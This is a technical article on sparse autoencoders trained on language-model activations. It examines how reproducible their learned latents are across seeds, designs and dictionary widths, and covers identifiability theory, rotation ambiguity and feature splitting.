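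Model size is also a poor predictor of reproducibility. Gemma-2 2B is many times larger than GPT-2, but at the same widths its dictionaries are more stable in all three layers than GPT-2's are in any layer. The 30% on Llama 3 8B could reflect dictionary width rather than model size, because Paulo and Belrose changed both.

The effect of depth also varies by model. On GPT-2 and Gemma, the unstable share generally falls in later layers. On GPT-2 with 16,384 latents, it drops from 22% at layer 4 to 3% at layer 10. On Pythia 160M, Paulo and Belrose found that the overlap was nearly constant across the middle layers and lower in the earliest layers and the last. They also found that latents from MLP outputs overlapped more than those from the residual stream on GPT-2 and SmolLM, another small language model, but not on Pythia.

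### Longer training helps, up to a point

With more training, more latents reappear across seeds, and most of the gain comes early. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs in their main GPT-2 setting on 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share of latents dropped at first and then levelled off, falling only from about 10% at 1 billion tokens to about 8% at 10 billion. The stable share kept rising, but more and more slowly.

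On Pythia-70m, the share of stable latents follows an S-shaped curve over training at $k = 64$ and $k = 128$. Excluding latents that matched in only one of the two other runs, Lim and colleagues counted 15% as stable at 50 million tokens and 76% at 1 billion. At $k = 256$ the stable share stayed near zero at every checkpoint, so longer training doesn't increase stability in every setting.

Reconstruction quality is a bad signal for when to stop training, because an SAE can reconstruct activations nearly as well as it ever will while most of its latents are still far from where they will end up. Ghosh and colleagues measured reconstruction with loss recovered, a score that is 1 if the language model predicts the next token as well from the SAE's reconstruction as from the original activations. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the average score after 5 million tokens was only 0.007 below that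 of the 500-million-token reference, though just 2% of the latents had a strict match in the reference. At 50 million tokens, the gap was 0.002, but still only 29% of the latents had a strict match.

Independent seeds would probably agree even less at these budgets if, as seems likely, the short and long runs began from the same weights.

The same caution applies to Gemma Scope. Its SAEs share a seed, so any two with the same dimensions probably started from the same weights, which inflates their measured similarity. Gemma Scope also can't be used to measure seed dependence, which requires at least two seeds. The Gemma-2 figures in the table above come from SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained for that purpose.

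### Rare latents and common ones

Latents that fire often tend to reappear more reliably. Song and colleagues grouped the matched pairs from two TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M by how often the latents fired:

| Firings per million tokens | Pairs | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

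The spread within each group is wide. The standard deviation in the second row is 0.30, so many rare latents recur almost exactly while others have no real counterpart.

Paulo and Belrose found a less consistent relationship between how often a latent fires and whether it reappears. The latents that fired most often had counterparts in all eight other SAEs, and those that fired least often had none, but a significant number of orphans fired more often than latents shared by all nine. Lim and colleagues tested how well frequency alone predicts whether a latent is stable. Their score was the probability that a randomly chosen stable latent ranks above a randomly chosen unstable one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Frequency scored 0.61 on Pythia-70m and 0.49 on GPT-2. Frequency therefore affects stability in some dictionaries but is nearly useless for picking out the latents that will reappear.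 Part of the difference from Song's result may come from the sample, since Lim's group excluded latents that fired fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens, and the least consistent latents in Song's data are rarer than that.

### Whether TopK or ReLU dictionaries reproduce better

Before Paulo and Belrose, Leask and colleagues and Braun and colleagues had both found that more than 90% of latents were shared between seeds on GPT-2, which suggested that the seed mattered little. Both groups used ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty and smaller dictionaries than Paulo and Belrose did. When Paulo and Belrose compared SAE designs on GPT-2, they found more overlap between seeds for ReLU SAEs than for TopK SAEs, even at the same level of sparsity. Gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly, also overlapped more than TopK SAEs.

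Gerasimov and colleagues obtained the same ranking with their reappearance probabilities. All the SAEs in this comparison have 16,384 latents and learned from layer 7 of GPT-2:

| Design | Active latents | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 8.0% | 56.0% |
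| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 29 | 0.841 | 4.9% | 62.4% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

(HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to reconstruct well at several values of $k$ at once.)

A third study, by Ghosh and colleagues, found a similar pattern. With 50 million tokens of training, 47% of ReLU latents on Gemma-2-2B had a strict match in the reference SAE, compared with 29% of BatchTopK latents. The shares were 30% and 18% on Qwen3-8B, and 32% and 15% on Pythia 160M.

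This evidence is weaker than it looks. At 5 million tokens the ReLU share was more than ten times the BatchTopK share on every model, but by 50 million the ratio had shrunk to about two or less, so part of ReLU's lead may only reflect BatchTopK dictionaries taking longer to settle. If the runs did start from the same weights, a ReLU latent that training had barely changed would also match its counterpart in the other run. The designs also differed in sparsity. With the lightest penalty, one ReLU SAE on Gemma-2-2B used nearly 1,300 latents per input, while the BatchTopK SAEs used 80 or 160.

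Song and colleagues found the opposite ranking. They trained seven designs on layer 8 of Pythia 160M, with three seeds each. TopK and BatchTopK had the highest PW-MCC, with Gated SAEs close behind. The standard ReLU SAE scored lower because it had a long tail of latents that fired rarely and matched badly. In their synthetic data, where the true directions are known, the average similarity to those directions was 0.97 for TopK and 0.63 for ReLU, which had peaked at 0.72 earlier in training.

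The synthetic result is little evidence about real models, because the data were built from exactly $k$ true directions at a time and the TopK SAE was given the correct $k$. The Pythia result is harder to dismiss. Song's group tuned each design separately for the highest PW-MCC, so the designs were not compared at equal sparsity, but the tuning should have helped ReLU as much as TopK. Ghosh and colleagues also used Pythia 160M but found ReLU ahead, so the choice of language model does not explain the disagreement.

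The ReLU dictionaries themselves differed. Song's had many rare, poorly matched latents, while only 0.3% to 0.6% of the latents in Gerasimov's were unstable, so very few could have been of this kind. The two groups used different text, different amounts of it and different training recipes, and neither isolated what produced the poorly matched latents. At most, we can conclude that ReLU SAEs can be much more reproducible than TopK SAEs at the same sparsity, as two groups found on GPT-2, and that a different recipe can remove this advantage.

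However, the ReLU SAE in the table leaves 16.7% of the variance unexplained, compared with 10.8% for the TopK SAE, even though the two have about the same number of active latents (62 and 64). Some of the ReLU SAE's agreement between seeds may come from leaving out whatever is hardest to represent.

Comparing ReLU and TopK SAEs at equal reconstruction is fairer to ReLU. At an explained variance of about 0.86, 76% of ReLU latents are stable, compared with 62% of TopK latents, but the ReLU SAE needs 91 active latents to reach that variance and the TopK SAE needs only 32. Someone who wants to describe each activation with few latents would give up a lot of sparsity for the 14-point gain in stability.

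At an explained variance of 0.902, JumpReLU has 60% stable and 4% unstable latents, compared with 50% and 12% for TopK. It uses 93 active latents to TopK's 80, a much smaller increase than ReLU requires. Similarly, Song and colleagues saw no strong trade-off between reconstruction and consistency in their experiments, and found that designs with similar reconstruction could differ substantially in PW-MCC. Good reconstruction therefore does not fully explain TopK's instability on GPT-2 at high explained variance. Even in the most favourable JumpReLU setting, though, more than a third of the latents fall short of reappearing in 95% of runs.

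## Why training runs disagree

Two SAEs that differ only in their seed are trained on the same activations with the same loss, so their dictionaries can differ for two reasons. Training may stop at a local optimum, a dictionary that no small adjustment improves although a better one exists elsewhere. Different starting weights then lead to different local optima, and a better optimiser might bring the runs together. Alternatively, the loss may have several equally good minima, so even a perfect optimiser could return a different dictionary each time. Making the runs agree would then require changing the loss or the data.

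A theorem by Ghosh and colleagues helps to separate the two causes. It compares an SAE trained on a full sample of activations with one trained on a random fraction of that sample. As the sample grows, the two SAEs' encoder directions converge, up to reordering, and so do their decoder directions, under four assumptions:

- Common objective: both runs use the same SAE design, preprocessing, sparsity mechanism and loss weights.
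- Statistical consistency: the average loss on each sample converges to the average loss over the whole distribution of activations.
- Optimisation consistency: training gets closer and closer to the best dictionary for its sample as the sample grows.
- Identifiability: every dictionary that minimises the loss over the whole distribution has the same encoder and decoder directions, up to one shared reordering, and a definite gap separates these from any other set of directions.

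A common objective and statistical consistency make both runs minimise nearly the same function. Optimisation consistency brings each run close to a minimum of that function. Identifiability means that only one set of directions gives the minimum, so both runs end up close to the same directions.

Runs in a seed experiment share the same objective and data. If they still disagree after long training, either optimisation consistency has failed and the runs are at local optima, or identifiability has failed and several dictionaries tie for the lowest loss. These two failures are hard to distinguish in practice, because the gap in loss between the best dictionary and a rival may be too small for training to separate them. A run that settles on such a rival is both at a local optimum and nearly tied with the best dictionary.

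### When a sparse dictionary is unique

Sparsity can leave only one way to write an activation as a sum of a dictionary's directions. Song and colleagues describe when this happens with the spark condition, which comes from the literature on sparse recovery. A dictionary $A$ satisfies it at sparsity $k$ if, for any two codes $f$ and $f'$ with at most $k$ nonzero entries each,

$$Af = Af' \ \Rightarrow\ f = f'$$

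The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them is zero even though the weights are not all zero. The spark is greater than $2k$ exactly when no two different codes with at most $k$ nonzero entries produce the same vector. If two such codes did, subtracting one from the other would give a weighted sum of at most $2k$ directions that equals zero.

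The spark condition makes the code unique once the dictionary is known. For the dictionary itself, Song and colleagues adapt a theorem from Hillar and Sommer's *When Can Dictionary Learning Uniquely Recover Sparse Data From Subsamples?* (2015). For a dictionary of width $m$, there is a set of

$$N = k\binom{m}{k}^2$$

sparse codes, the witness set, with a special property. Suppose that two dictionaries both satisfy the spark condition, and that both rebuild exactly the activations that these codes generate, using at most $k$ directions each time. Then the two dictionaries must be the same up to reordering and rescaling.

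Song and colleagues give three conditions under which the theorem covers a TopK SAE. The SAE must use exactly $k$ latents per input, which TopK ensures. Its reconstruction error must be close to zero on data that contain the witness set. And when its decoder turns a sparse code into a vector, its encoder must recover the same code from that vector. They prove that this round-trip property implies the spark condition, because if two different codes decoded to the same vector, the encoder could not recover both.

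The theorem compares dictionaries that already fit the data exactly and does not show that training will find one. It is therefore relevant to whether different dictionaries can fit equally well, but not to whether training runs get stuck in local optima.

### What fails on real activations

For the main GPT-2 experiment in the previous section, with 16,384 latents and $k = 64$, the witness set has about $N = 10^{363}$ examples, while those SAEs trained on $10^9$ tokens. The theorem gives a sufficient number of examples, so smaller samples may also work. In Song's small synthetic test, with 16 true directions and $k = 3$, the formula gives 940,800 examples, but the SAEs trained on 50,000 and still recovered the directions almost perfectly.

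The harder problem is that the witness set concerns the process that generates the activations, which researchers cannot observe. Song and colleagues therefore treat high agreement on real models as evidence of approximate consistency and claim no formal guarantee. TopK forces the SAE to use $k$ latents, but it can't make the activations sums of $k$ fixed directions. The GPT-2 SAEs also reconstructed the activations imperfectly, leaving 10.8% of the variance unexplained.

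Real dictionaries may also break the spark condition. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) cites an earlier finding that trained SAEs often contain pairs of latents with nearly opposite directions. Activations in the usual designs cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to cover both ends of one axis. If the two directions are exactly opposite, they are linearly dependent, so the spark is 2 and the condition fails for every $k$. Any three latents in one plane are also linearly dependent, so the spark is at most 3 and the condition fails for every $k$ above 1.

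When reconstruction is imperfect, directions that are almost dependent cause much the same problems as dependent ones. Nelson and colleagues therefore use a graded requirement, the restricted isometry property, which requires decoding to roughly preserve the length of any sparse code. Checking this for every combination of latents is infeasible, and they say it is poorly understood whether SAEs learn dictionaries that make the codes recoverable. They also doubt that the usual encoder, a single linear layer followed by a sparsifying step, can compute the best sparse code even for a known, fixed dictionary.

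The spark condition also limits $k$. In a space of $n$ dimensions, any $n+1$ directions are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most $n+1$ and the condition can hold only if $k$ is at most $n/2$. Pythia-70m has 512 dimensions, so its limit is 256, which is also the value of $k$ at which the share of stable latents fell to 3%. A lack of uniqueness may explain that drop, but more than two-thirds of the latents in those SAEs were dead, which could also explain it.

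This leaves open whether a network's activations are sparse sums of fixed directions. Zhou and Klindt (2026) prove in *Complete or Sparse* that they can be, for an idealised network that learns to classify inputs. In this setup, a few active hidden variables generate each input, and the correct label depends on them through a linear compression that satisfies the spark condition. If the layer has at least as many dimensions as the labels depend on, the best network's activations contain a linear function of the variables that also satisfies the spark condition, so sparse recovery can find each variable. If the layer has fewer dimensions, the best representation is generally nonlinear and the guarantee no longer holds.

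In their simulations, when the labels depended on eight dimensions, a nonlinear encoder did better than a linear one at widths of two, four and six, but both reached nearly zero error at widths of eight and above. Predicting the next token is also a classification task, but nobody knows how many dimensions it requires for natural language, so we can't tell from the theorem which side of this threshold a given language model falls on.

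### Too many latents, or too few

An SAE's width relative to the number of true directions also affects agreement. Song and colleagues tested this on synthetic data. In the table, recovery is the average similarity to the known true directions, and agreement is PW-MCC.

| Latents | True directions | Recovery | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 0.97 | close to recovery |
| 160 | 80 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
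| 80 | 800 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

When a TopK SAE has as many latents as there are true directions, it approximately meets the theorem's conditions, and different seeds find nearly the same dictionary. When it has more, each run still recovers the true directions well, but the runs agree less because their surplus latents differ. Song and colleagues ranked the 160 latents by their similarity to the true directions and found that the similarity stayed high well beyond the 80th, which shows that the SAE had learned several near-copies of each direction. Small differences between the copies then determine which one is matched in each run, an effect they call selection ambiguity.

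With too little capacity, no dictionary of that size can fit the data exactly, so the theorem does not apply, and the runs recover less and agree less. The recovery figure of 0.75 also overstates how well these SAEs do. Song and colleagues report that the activations in a nearly identical experiment had only 20 dimensions. In a space that small, a random direction has an absolute cosine of roughly two-thirds with the nearest of 800 others, so 0.75 is not far above chance.

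One dictionary can have spare latents for common groups of features and too few for rare ones. Song and colleagues divided the 800 true directions in their synthetic data into ten groups and made some groups far more common than others, as words are in natural text. The number of latents a group received grew roughly as its frequency to the power 1.34, so a group twice as common as another got about two and a half times as many. This imbalance would explain why rare latents agreed less between seeds in Song's Pythia data, although the link between frequency and agreement almost vanished in the synthetic data when the groups' frequencies were most unequal.

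Nobody knows how many true directions a language model has, but some evidence suggests that surplus copies are not the main cause of disagreement between SAEs trained on one. Lim and colleagues looked for near-duplicate latents within their Pythia-70m dictionaries and found almost none at any of their three values of $k$, even when they counted only live latents. Song and colleagues also think SAEs on language models have too few latents overall.

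### Two dictionaries for one plane

Ties can arise without any surplus. Suppose a model represents the hour of the day as a direction in a plane, with midnight at 0 degrees and noon at 180. One SAE has three latents for this plane, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees (midnight, 8 a.m. and 4 p.m.), and another has three at 60, 180 and 300 degrees (4 a.m., noon and 8 p.m.).

Both can rebuild every point in the plane with at most two active latents. Take a point at distance $r$ from the origin and at an angle $\theta$ between 0 and 120 degrees, and let $u_0$ and $u_{120}$ be the first SAE's latents on either side of it. Then

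$$x = r\,\frac{\sin(120^\circ - \theta)}{\sin 120^\circ}\,u_{0} + r\,\frac{\sin\theta}{\sin 120^\circ}\,u_{120}$$

Both weights are nonnegative, as SAE activations must be. The same formula covers the other two sectors, and rotating the solution by 60 degrees gives the one for the second SAE. But the closest latents in the two dictionaries are 60 degrees apart, so no pair has a cosine above 0.5, and at a threshold of 0.7 all six latents are orphans. An automated interpreter might label one of the first SAE's latents "around midnight" and find no such latent in the second.

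(PW-MCC, which ignores sign, would rate the two dictionaries as identical, because each latent in one points exactly opposite to a latent in the other.)

These are two of infinitely many solutions, because any rotation of the three latents works equally well. The spark condition fails here, so uniqueness isn't guaranteed. Three directions in a plane have a spark of 3, and $k = 2$ requires more than 4. A real SAE's encoder could not compute the exact weights in the formula, because they follow a different linear rule on each side of a latent. But if the activations are spread evenly around the circle, rotating the encoder and decoder together leaves the average error unchanged, so every rotation still does equally well.

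If the activations cluster at certain hours, some solutions may no longer be tied. The two weights in the formula add up to $2r\cos(60^\circ - \theta)$, which is $r$ when the point lies on a latent and $2r$ when it lies halfway between two. An L1 penalty therefore favours latents that point at the clusters. A rule that only allows two active latents doesn't distinguish between the solutions when both are exact. This could partly explain why ReLU SAEs agreed more between seeds than TopK SAEs on GPT-2, but it is a conjecture from a toy example.

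The choice of threshold can hide the ambiguity. If each SAE has four evenly spaced latents instead of three, every latent lies within 45 degrees of one in the other set, however the two sets are rotated. Their cosine similarity is at least 0.707, so every latent has a match at a threshold of 0.7. The dictionaries appear to agree, although the basis is just as arbitrary as before. Even three latents would not always produce disagreement, since two randomly rotated sets would match at 0.7 about three times in four.

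Accidental matches become much rarer as the number of dimensions grows. The directions within a cosine of 0.7 of a given latent cover about a quarter of a circle, 15% of a sphere in three dimensions and almost none of a sphere in hundreds of dimensions. If rotation explains why some latents almost never reappear, it must happen in subspaces with considerably more than two dimensions.

Even if two training runs learned the same dictionary, they could activate different latents on the same input. Suppose that a single dictionary contained all six latents. An encoder could then reconstruct the point at 60 degrees perfectly by activating either the latent at 60 degrees alone or the latents at 0 and 120 degrees equally. Nelson and colleagues prove more generally that, for some dictionaries, two equally accurate encoders can activate different latents on the same inputs.

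In this example, the hour of the day is a concept manifold, a curved set of points along which a concept varies. A circle has no privileged set of directions for an SAE to find. Gerasimov's group summarises *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) as arguing that concepts with several dimensions can have several valid SAE bases, so disagreement between seeds is expected.

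Nelson and colleagues also picture SAEs as covering curved surfaces with flat patches, but they argue that the patches are identifiable if the reconstruction is good, the data sample the surface densely, and latents that occur together are distinct enough and occur in varied enough combinations. The three latents in the plane are not distinct enough, because they share only two dimensions. The two accounts are therefore compatible, but it is still unclear how often the latents of real SAEs share too few dimensions.

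### Evidence for shared subspaces

Gerasimov and colleagues looked for this kind of ambiguity in their 96 GPT-2 dictionaries. If dictionaries trained from different seeds use different bases for the same region, their individual latents will not match, but the regions those latents span should be similar.

They first measured how many dimensions the unstable latents occupy. They placed the decoder directions in a matrix and computed its singular values $\sigma_k$, which measure how far the directions extend along a set of perpendicular axes. The effective rank is

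$$\text{ER} = \exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\right), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

The effective rank of a set of directions equals $r$ if they extend equally along $r$ axes and not at all along the others. In samples of equal size, the effective rank of the unstable latents was 59% to 65% of the 768 dimensions, depending on how strictly Gerasimov's group defined "unstable", compared with 80% to 81% for stable latents.

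They then tested whether the region is the same in every run. A simple classifier learned to recognise a run's unstable latents from their decoder directions alone. Its F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with 1 being perfect) levelled off at around 0.7 and was almost the same on a different seed's dictionary. The main axes of one seed's unstable latents also accounted for nearly as much of the variation among another seed's unstable latents as that seed's own axes did.

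These results show that the unstable latents from different seeds are not scattered at random, but they are weaker evidence that the latents are rotated versions of one another. An effective rank of 59% to 65% means that the latents span some 450 to 500 dimensions, which is most of the space. The regions they occupy could also be similar only because every SAE places its latents where the activations vary most, even if the latents within those regions had no closer correspondence.

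To show that rotation could be enough to make training runs disagree, Gerasimov's group built a synthetic model with 100 true directions in 32 dimensions. Eighty were unrestricted and twenty lay in one plane. The group summed eight of these directions to make each activation, then trained TopK SAEs on the data with several seeds. The unrestricted directions reappeared across seeds almost every time and matched the true directions almost exactly. Those in the plane reappeared with a probability of about 0.25 and matched much less well. The latents learned for the plane had a lower effective rank than the others, and their subspaces were clearly more similar across seeds than expected by chance.

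The experiment reproduces the pattern seen in GPT-2, but rotation within the plane may not fully explain it. An SAE needs at least three latents to cover a plane with non-negative weights, and three evenly spaced ones would match about three-quarters of all directions in the plane, so a match probability of 0.25 is much lower than rotation alone would give. The learned latents probably also pointed partly out of the plane, which would fit with subspaces that are similar but not identical between seeds.

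### Latents with close neighbours recur more often

Lim and colleagues found that latents in more crowded parts of a dictionary were more reproducible. They had expected the opposite, as the plane example might suggest, because latents in crowded regions have the most room to exchange places. They measured crowding as the mean cosine between a latent's decoder direction and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. On Pythia-70m, crowding predicted stability with an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.61 for activation frequency.

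No other single statistic predicted as well as crowding. The latent's contribution to reconstruction scored 0.802 and its mean activation 0.780, while a classifier that used all six statistics reached 0.869. Crowding was also the best single predictor on GPT-2, but it scored only 0.698 there.

Latents in crowded regions may recur across training runs more often than isolated ones for two reasons. Crowded regions may hold concepts important enough to claim latents in every run, while isolated latents may be accidents of the starting weights. Alternatively, on Gerasimov's account, a crowded region may be a shared subspace, in which another seed's dictionary will always have some direction within 0.7 of a given latent, whether or not it is the same latent. In the plane, four latents always found a match and three did not, which illustrates how this could happen.

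Lim's activation check contradicts the second explanation. If matches in crowded regions were accidental, a latent's second-best match should often be nearly as good as its best. Instead, the best matches fired on the same text while the second-best did not, and the best matches agreed most closely in crowded regions. Lim's group also used its random-rotation control to test whether density alone could create the link between crowding and stability. When the group labelled the latents that best matched a rotated dictionary as stable, crowding predicted the labels no better than chance, with a score of 0.501.

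The activation test supports the view that crowded latents are genuine counterparts, but it doesn't rule out shared subspaces as an explanation for the unstable latents. It covered only latents that had already matched, while Gerasimov's account concerns those that had not. Both findings can hold if unstable latents are spread thinly over a region of several hundred dimensions. Such latents would have few close neighbours in their own dictionary, and two training runs that sampled the region differently would rarely learn similar directions. Neither group tested this directly.

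### Poor search or genuine tie

Unfinished training is unlikely to account for all of the disagreement, since the share of unstable features on GPT-2 levelled off well above zero. That doesn't show whether the rest comes from local optima or from several equally good solutions, because a run would stay at either once it got there.

Another of Gerasimov's results suggests that the loss itself contributes to the disagreement between runs. The researchers started an SAE from latents that had recurred across many seeds and trained it briefly, and some of those latents moved towards directions that recur less often. If unstable latents were only optimization mistakes, a run that started from stable ones would be unlikely to produce them, so the unstable directions seem to be useful for reconstruction.

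The other result comes from the synthetic plane. The researchers took inputs on which exactly one unstable latent was active and added that latent's direction back to the reconstruction error. If the SAE had everything else right, this should leave one of the true directions. They clustered the resulting vectors, and the cluster centres were substantially closer to the true directions than the SAE's own latents were. The data therefore contained information the SAE had not used.

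The researchers then fixed these better directions in the decoder and retrained the encoder, but explained variance did not improve. In this case the data contained enough information to distinguish the true directions from the others, but the SAE's loss apparently did not favor them. The evidence is limited because the clustering only partly recovered the directions and the retrained encoder might also have been stuck. The method also required knowing the number of true directions, which is impossible for a real model.

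Gerasimov and colleagues say they have not shown that every unstable latent in a language model comes from an arbitrary choice of basis, and their evidence does not rule out local optima as the cause of the rest. A more direct test would train many seeds and check whether the runs with the lowest final loss agree with one another more than the others do. If they did, a better search could recover a common dictionary, but if the best runs still disagreed, that would suggest that different dictionaries can reach about the same loss.

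## What changes when the dictionary gets wider

Seed experiments hold the dictionary's width fixed, but researchers also choose that width before training. If latents were the model's own units, a wider SAE should keep the latents of a narrower one and add some that were missing. If it instead replaces them with a finer set, the units researchers find depend on the width they chose.

### Latents that split and latents that appear

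Bricken and colleagues reported in 2023 that several more specific latents in a wider dictionary can replace a single latent in a narrower one, which they called feature splitting. One of their narrower dictionaries had a single latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. A wider dictionary had three: one fired on letters in base64 text, one on digits, and one on base64 that encodes ASCII text. Latents for particular kinds of mathematics likewise replaced a single latent for mathematical text.

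In 2024, Anthropic trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet. Some latents seemed to split as the dictionary got wider. Peng and colleagues point out that a smaller dictionary had a broader latent for San Francisco, while the largest had latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio close to its latent for the Golden Gate Bridge. Other latents seemed to be new, such as those Leask and colleagues cite for individual chemical elements that a smaller SAE did not represent.

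Splitting matters to anyone who uses a latent as a detector. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post, pairs safety-related latents from the 1-million dictionary with counterparts in the 34-million one. A latent for descriptions of making weapons or drugs has a counterpart for descriptions of making drugs. Someone monitoring that counterpart would need another latent to detect descriptions of making weapons. The labels are short, so this is only an illustration.

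### Stitching latents from one SAE into another

Leask and colleagues test for completeness with a method called SAE stitching. It distinguishes latents in the wider SAE that only split what the narrower SAE already captured from latents that add something it lacked.

An SAE's output is a sum of contributions from its latents, so a researcher can take a latent from the wider SAE, with its encoder and decoder vectors, and add its contribution to the narrower SAE's output. The latent can be used unchanged because both SAEs reconstruct the same activations. The two SAEs' decoder offsets have to be averaged, but they are almost identical, with cosine similarities of at least 0.997.

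Let $e = x - \hat{x}$ be the part of an activation that the narrower SAE fails to reconstruct. Suppose that the new latent has activation $f$ and a decoder direction $w$ of length one. Adding it changes the squared error to

$$\|e - f w\|^2 = \|e\|^2 - 2f\,(e \cdot w) + f^2$$

The error falls only if $e \cdot w$ is greater than $f/2$, meaning the narrower SAE has left more than half of the latent's contribution unexplained. If the error falls on average, the latent is novel. If it rises, the latent repeats content the narrower SAE already had, and Leask and colleagues call it a reconstruction latent.

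They applied the test to their eight ReLU SAEs, trained on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. All eight had the same sparsity penalty and were trained on 300 million tokens of web text. Loss recovered is the score described earlier, where 1 is perfect.

| Latents | L0 | Mean squared error | Fall in error from previous width | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | | 0.915 |
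| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 18% | 0.942 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 15% | 0.955 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 14% | 0.965 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 10% | 0.971 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | 9% | 0.975 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 9% | 0.978 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 6% | 0.980 |

Each doubling of the dictionary width helps less than the one before, though in one case the two gains are nearly equal. L0 stops rising at about 6,144 latents, but the error falls by another 30% after that. Beyond this width, the SAEs improve by choosing about the same number of latents per input from a larger dictionary.

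Individual latents are more informative than a falling error, which doesn't show whether the narrower SAE lacked a concept or represented it coarsely. The 1,536-latent dictionary has a latent for the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the 768-latent dictionary have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. On inputs where this latent fires, the narrower SAE's error is 3.29, compared with 2.70 on other inputs. The wider SAE also does worse on these inputs, but its error rises by only half as much, from 2.23 to 2.52. Leask and colleagues found a similar pattern on average across the 657 latents in the wider dictionary (43% of the total) that had no close counterpart in the narrower one.

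### Swapping connected groups

Testing every combination of latents would take too much compute, so Leask and colleagues classify each latent in the wider dictionary by its highest cosine similarity with any latent in the narrower one. In the GPT-2 SAEs, a latent counts as novel if this similarity is below 0.7. Adding all the novel latents from the 1,536-latent dictionary to the 768-latent one lowered the error by almost 10%.

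Latents above the threshold can't simply be added, because the narrower SAE would then represent the same content twice. The latents they overlap with have to come out. Leask and colleagues draw a graph with the narrower SAE's latents on one side and the wider SAE's on the other, and link any two whose cosine exceeds the threshold. Each connected group is then swapped as a whole. The shape of a group shows what happened between the two widths:

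| Narrower SAE | Wider SAE | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| One latent | One latent | Both SAEs have the same latent |
| One latent | Several latents | The latent has split |
| Several latents | One latent | The wider SAE's latent combines several |
| None | One latent | The latent is novel |

Leask and colleagues found some groups of the third kind, which splitting alone would not produce. This suggests that some latents in wide dictionaries are compositions.

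They used these two operations to go from the 768-latent dictionary to the 12,288-latent one, doubling the width each time. At each step they first added the novel latents, which raised L0, and then swapped the connected groups, which lowered it on average.

The paper reports that adding novel latents and swapping latents both improve reconstruction on average, but according to the caption of a plot of individual swaps, swapping generally increases the error. The overall errors suggest that swaps do help on average, at least in the step from 768 to 1,536 latents. The wider SAE's error is 18% lower than the narrower one's, and adding the novel latents accounts for almost 10 percentage points of that. If the process ends at the wider SAE, the swaps together must account for the rest. Most swaps could still increase the error slightly if a few reduced it a lot, and the plot leaves out outliers.

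The experiment gives good evidence that narrow dictionaries are incomplete and that a wider dictionary does more than split a narrower one's features into finer ones.

### How sharp is the line between splitting and novelty?

Leask and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.7 through an exploratory analysis of how the error changed when they added latents with different cosines. They chose 0.4 from the same analysis of two Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. The finding that narrow dictionaries are incomplete rests on the fall in error and doesn't need an exact threshold. However, the count of 657 novel latents depends on the threshold, so novelty counts for GPT-2 and Gemma are not comparable.

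A simple case shows where a threshold near 0.7 could come from. Suppose that an activation consists only of the new latent's contribution, $x = fw$, and that the narrower SAE reconstructs it as well as possible with a single latent whose cosine with $w$ is $c$. The reconstruction removes a share $c^2$ of the squared length, leaving an error of $f^2(1 - c^2)$. Adding the new latent as well overshoots, and the error becomes $f^2c^2$. The change is

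$$f^2(2c^2 - 1)$$

This is zero when $c = 1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.707$. A cosine of about 0.7 therefore has a geometric meaning in this test, unlike in comparisons between seeds, but only if one latent does all the reconstruction.

If several latents in the narrower SAE each cover part of the new one, the threshold is lower. Three perpendicular latents that each have a cosine of 0.41 with the new latent together account for half of its squared length, so the error would start to rise at a cosine of about 0.41. This might explain the lower threshold on Gemma, but it is a conjecture.

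The same formula shows that splitting and novelty differ by degree. A wide dictionary might have a latent for uranium where a narrow one has a latent for chemical elements. If their cosine is 0.75, adding the uranium latent raises the error by $0.125f^2$, so it counts as a reconstruction latent and the elements latent appears to have split. If the cosine is 0.65, adding it lowers the error by $0.155f^2$, so it counts as novel. But the elements latent partly substitutes for the uranium latent in both cases, and the share of the uranium latent's squared length that it misses rises only from 44% to 58%.

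Two SAEs of the same width don't learn identical latents, so some latents would look novel by chance even if the width didn't change. Among Leask's GPT-2 SAEs of equal width, 94% of latents had a counterpart above 0.7. That gives a baseline of about 6% novel latents, far below the 43% found when the width doubled. The baseline would be much higher for the TopK dictionaries described earlier, so a stitching experiment on them would need an equal-width control to show that width caused the novel latents.

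### Why a sparsity penalty splits hierarchies

The training objective could explain why a base64 latent splits into three, so the split alone doesn't show that the language model lacks a general representation of base64.

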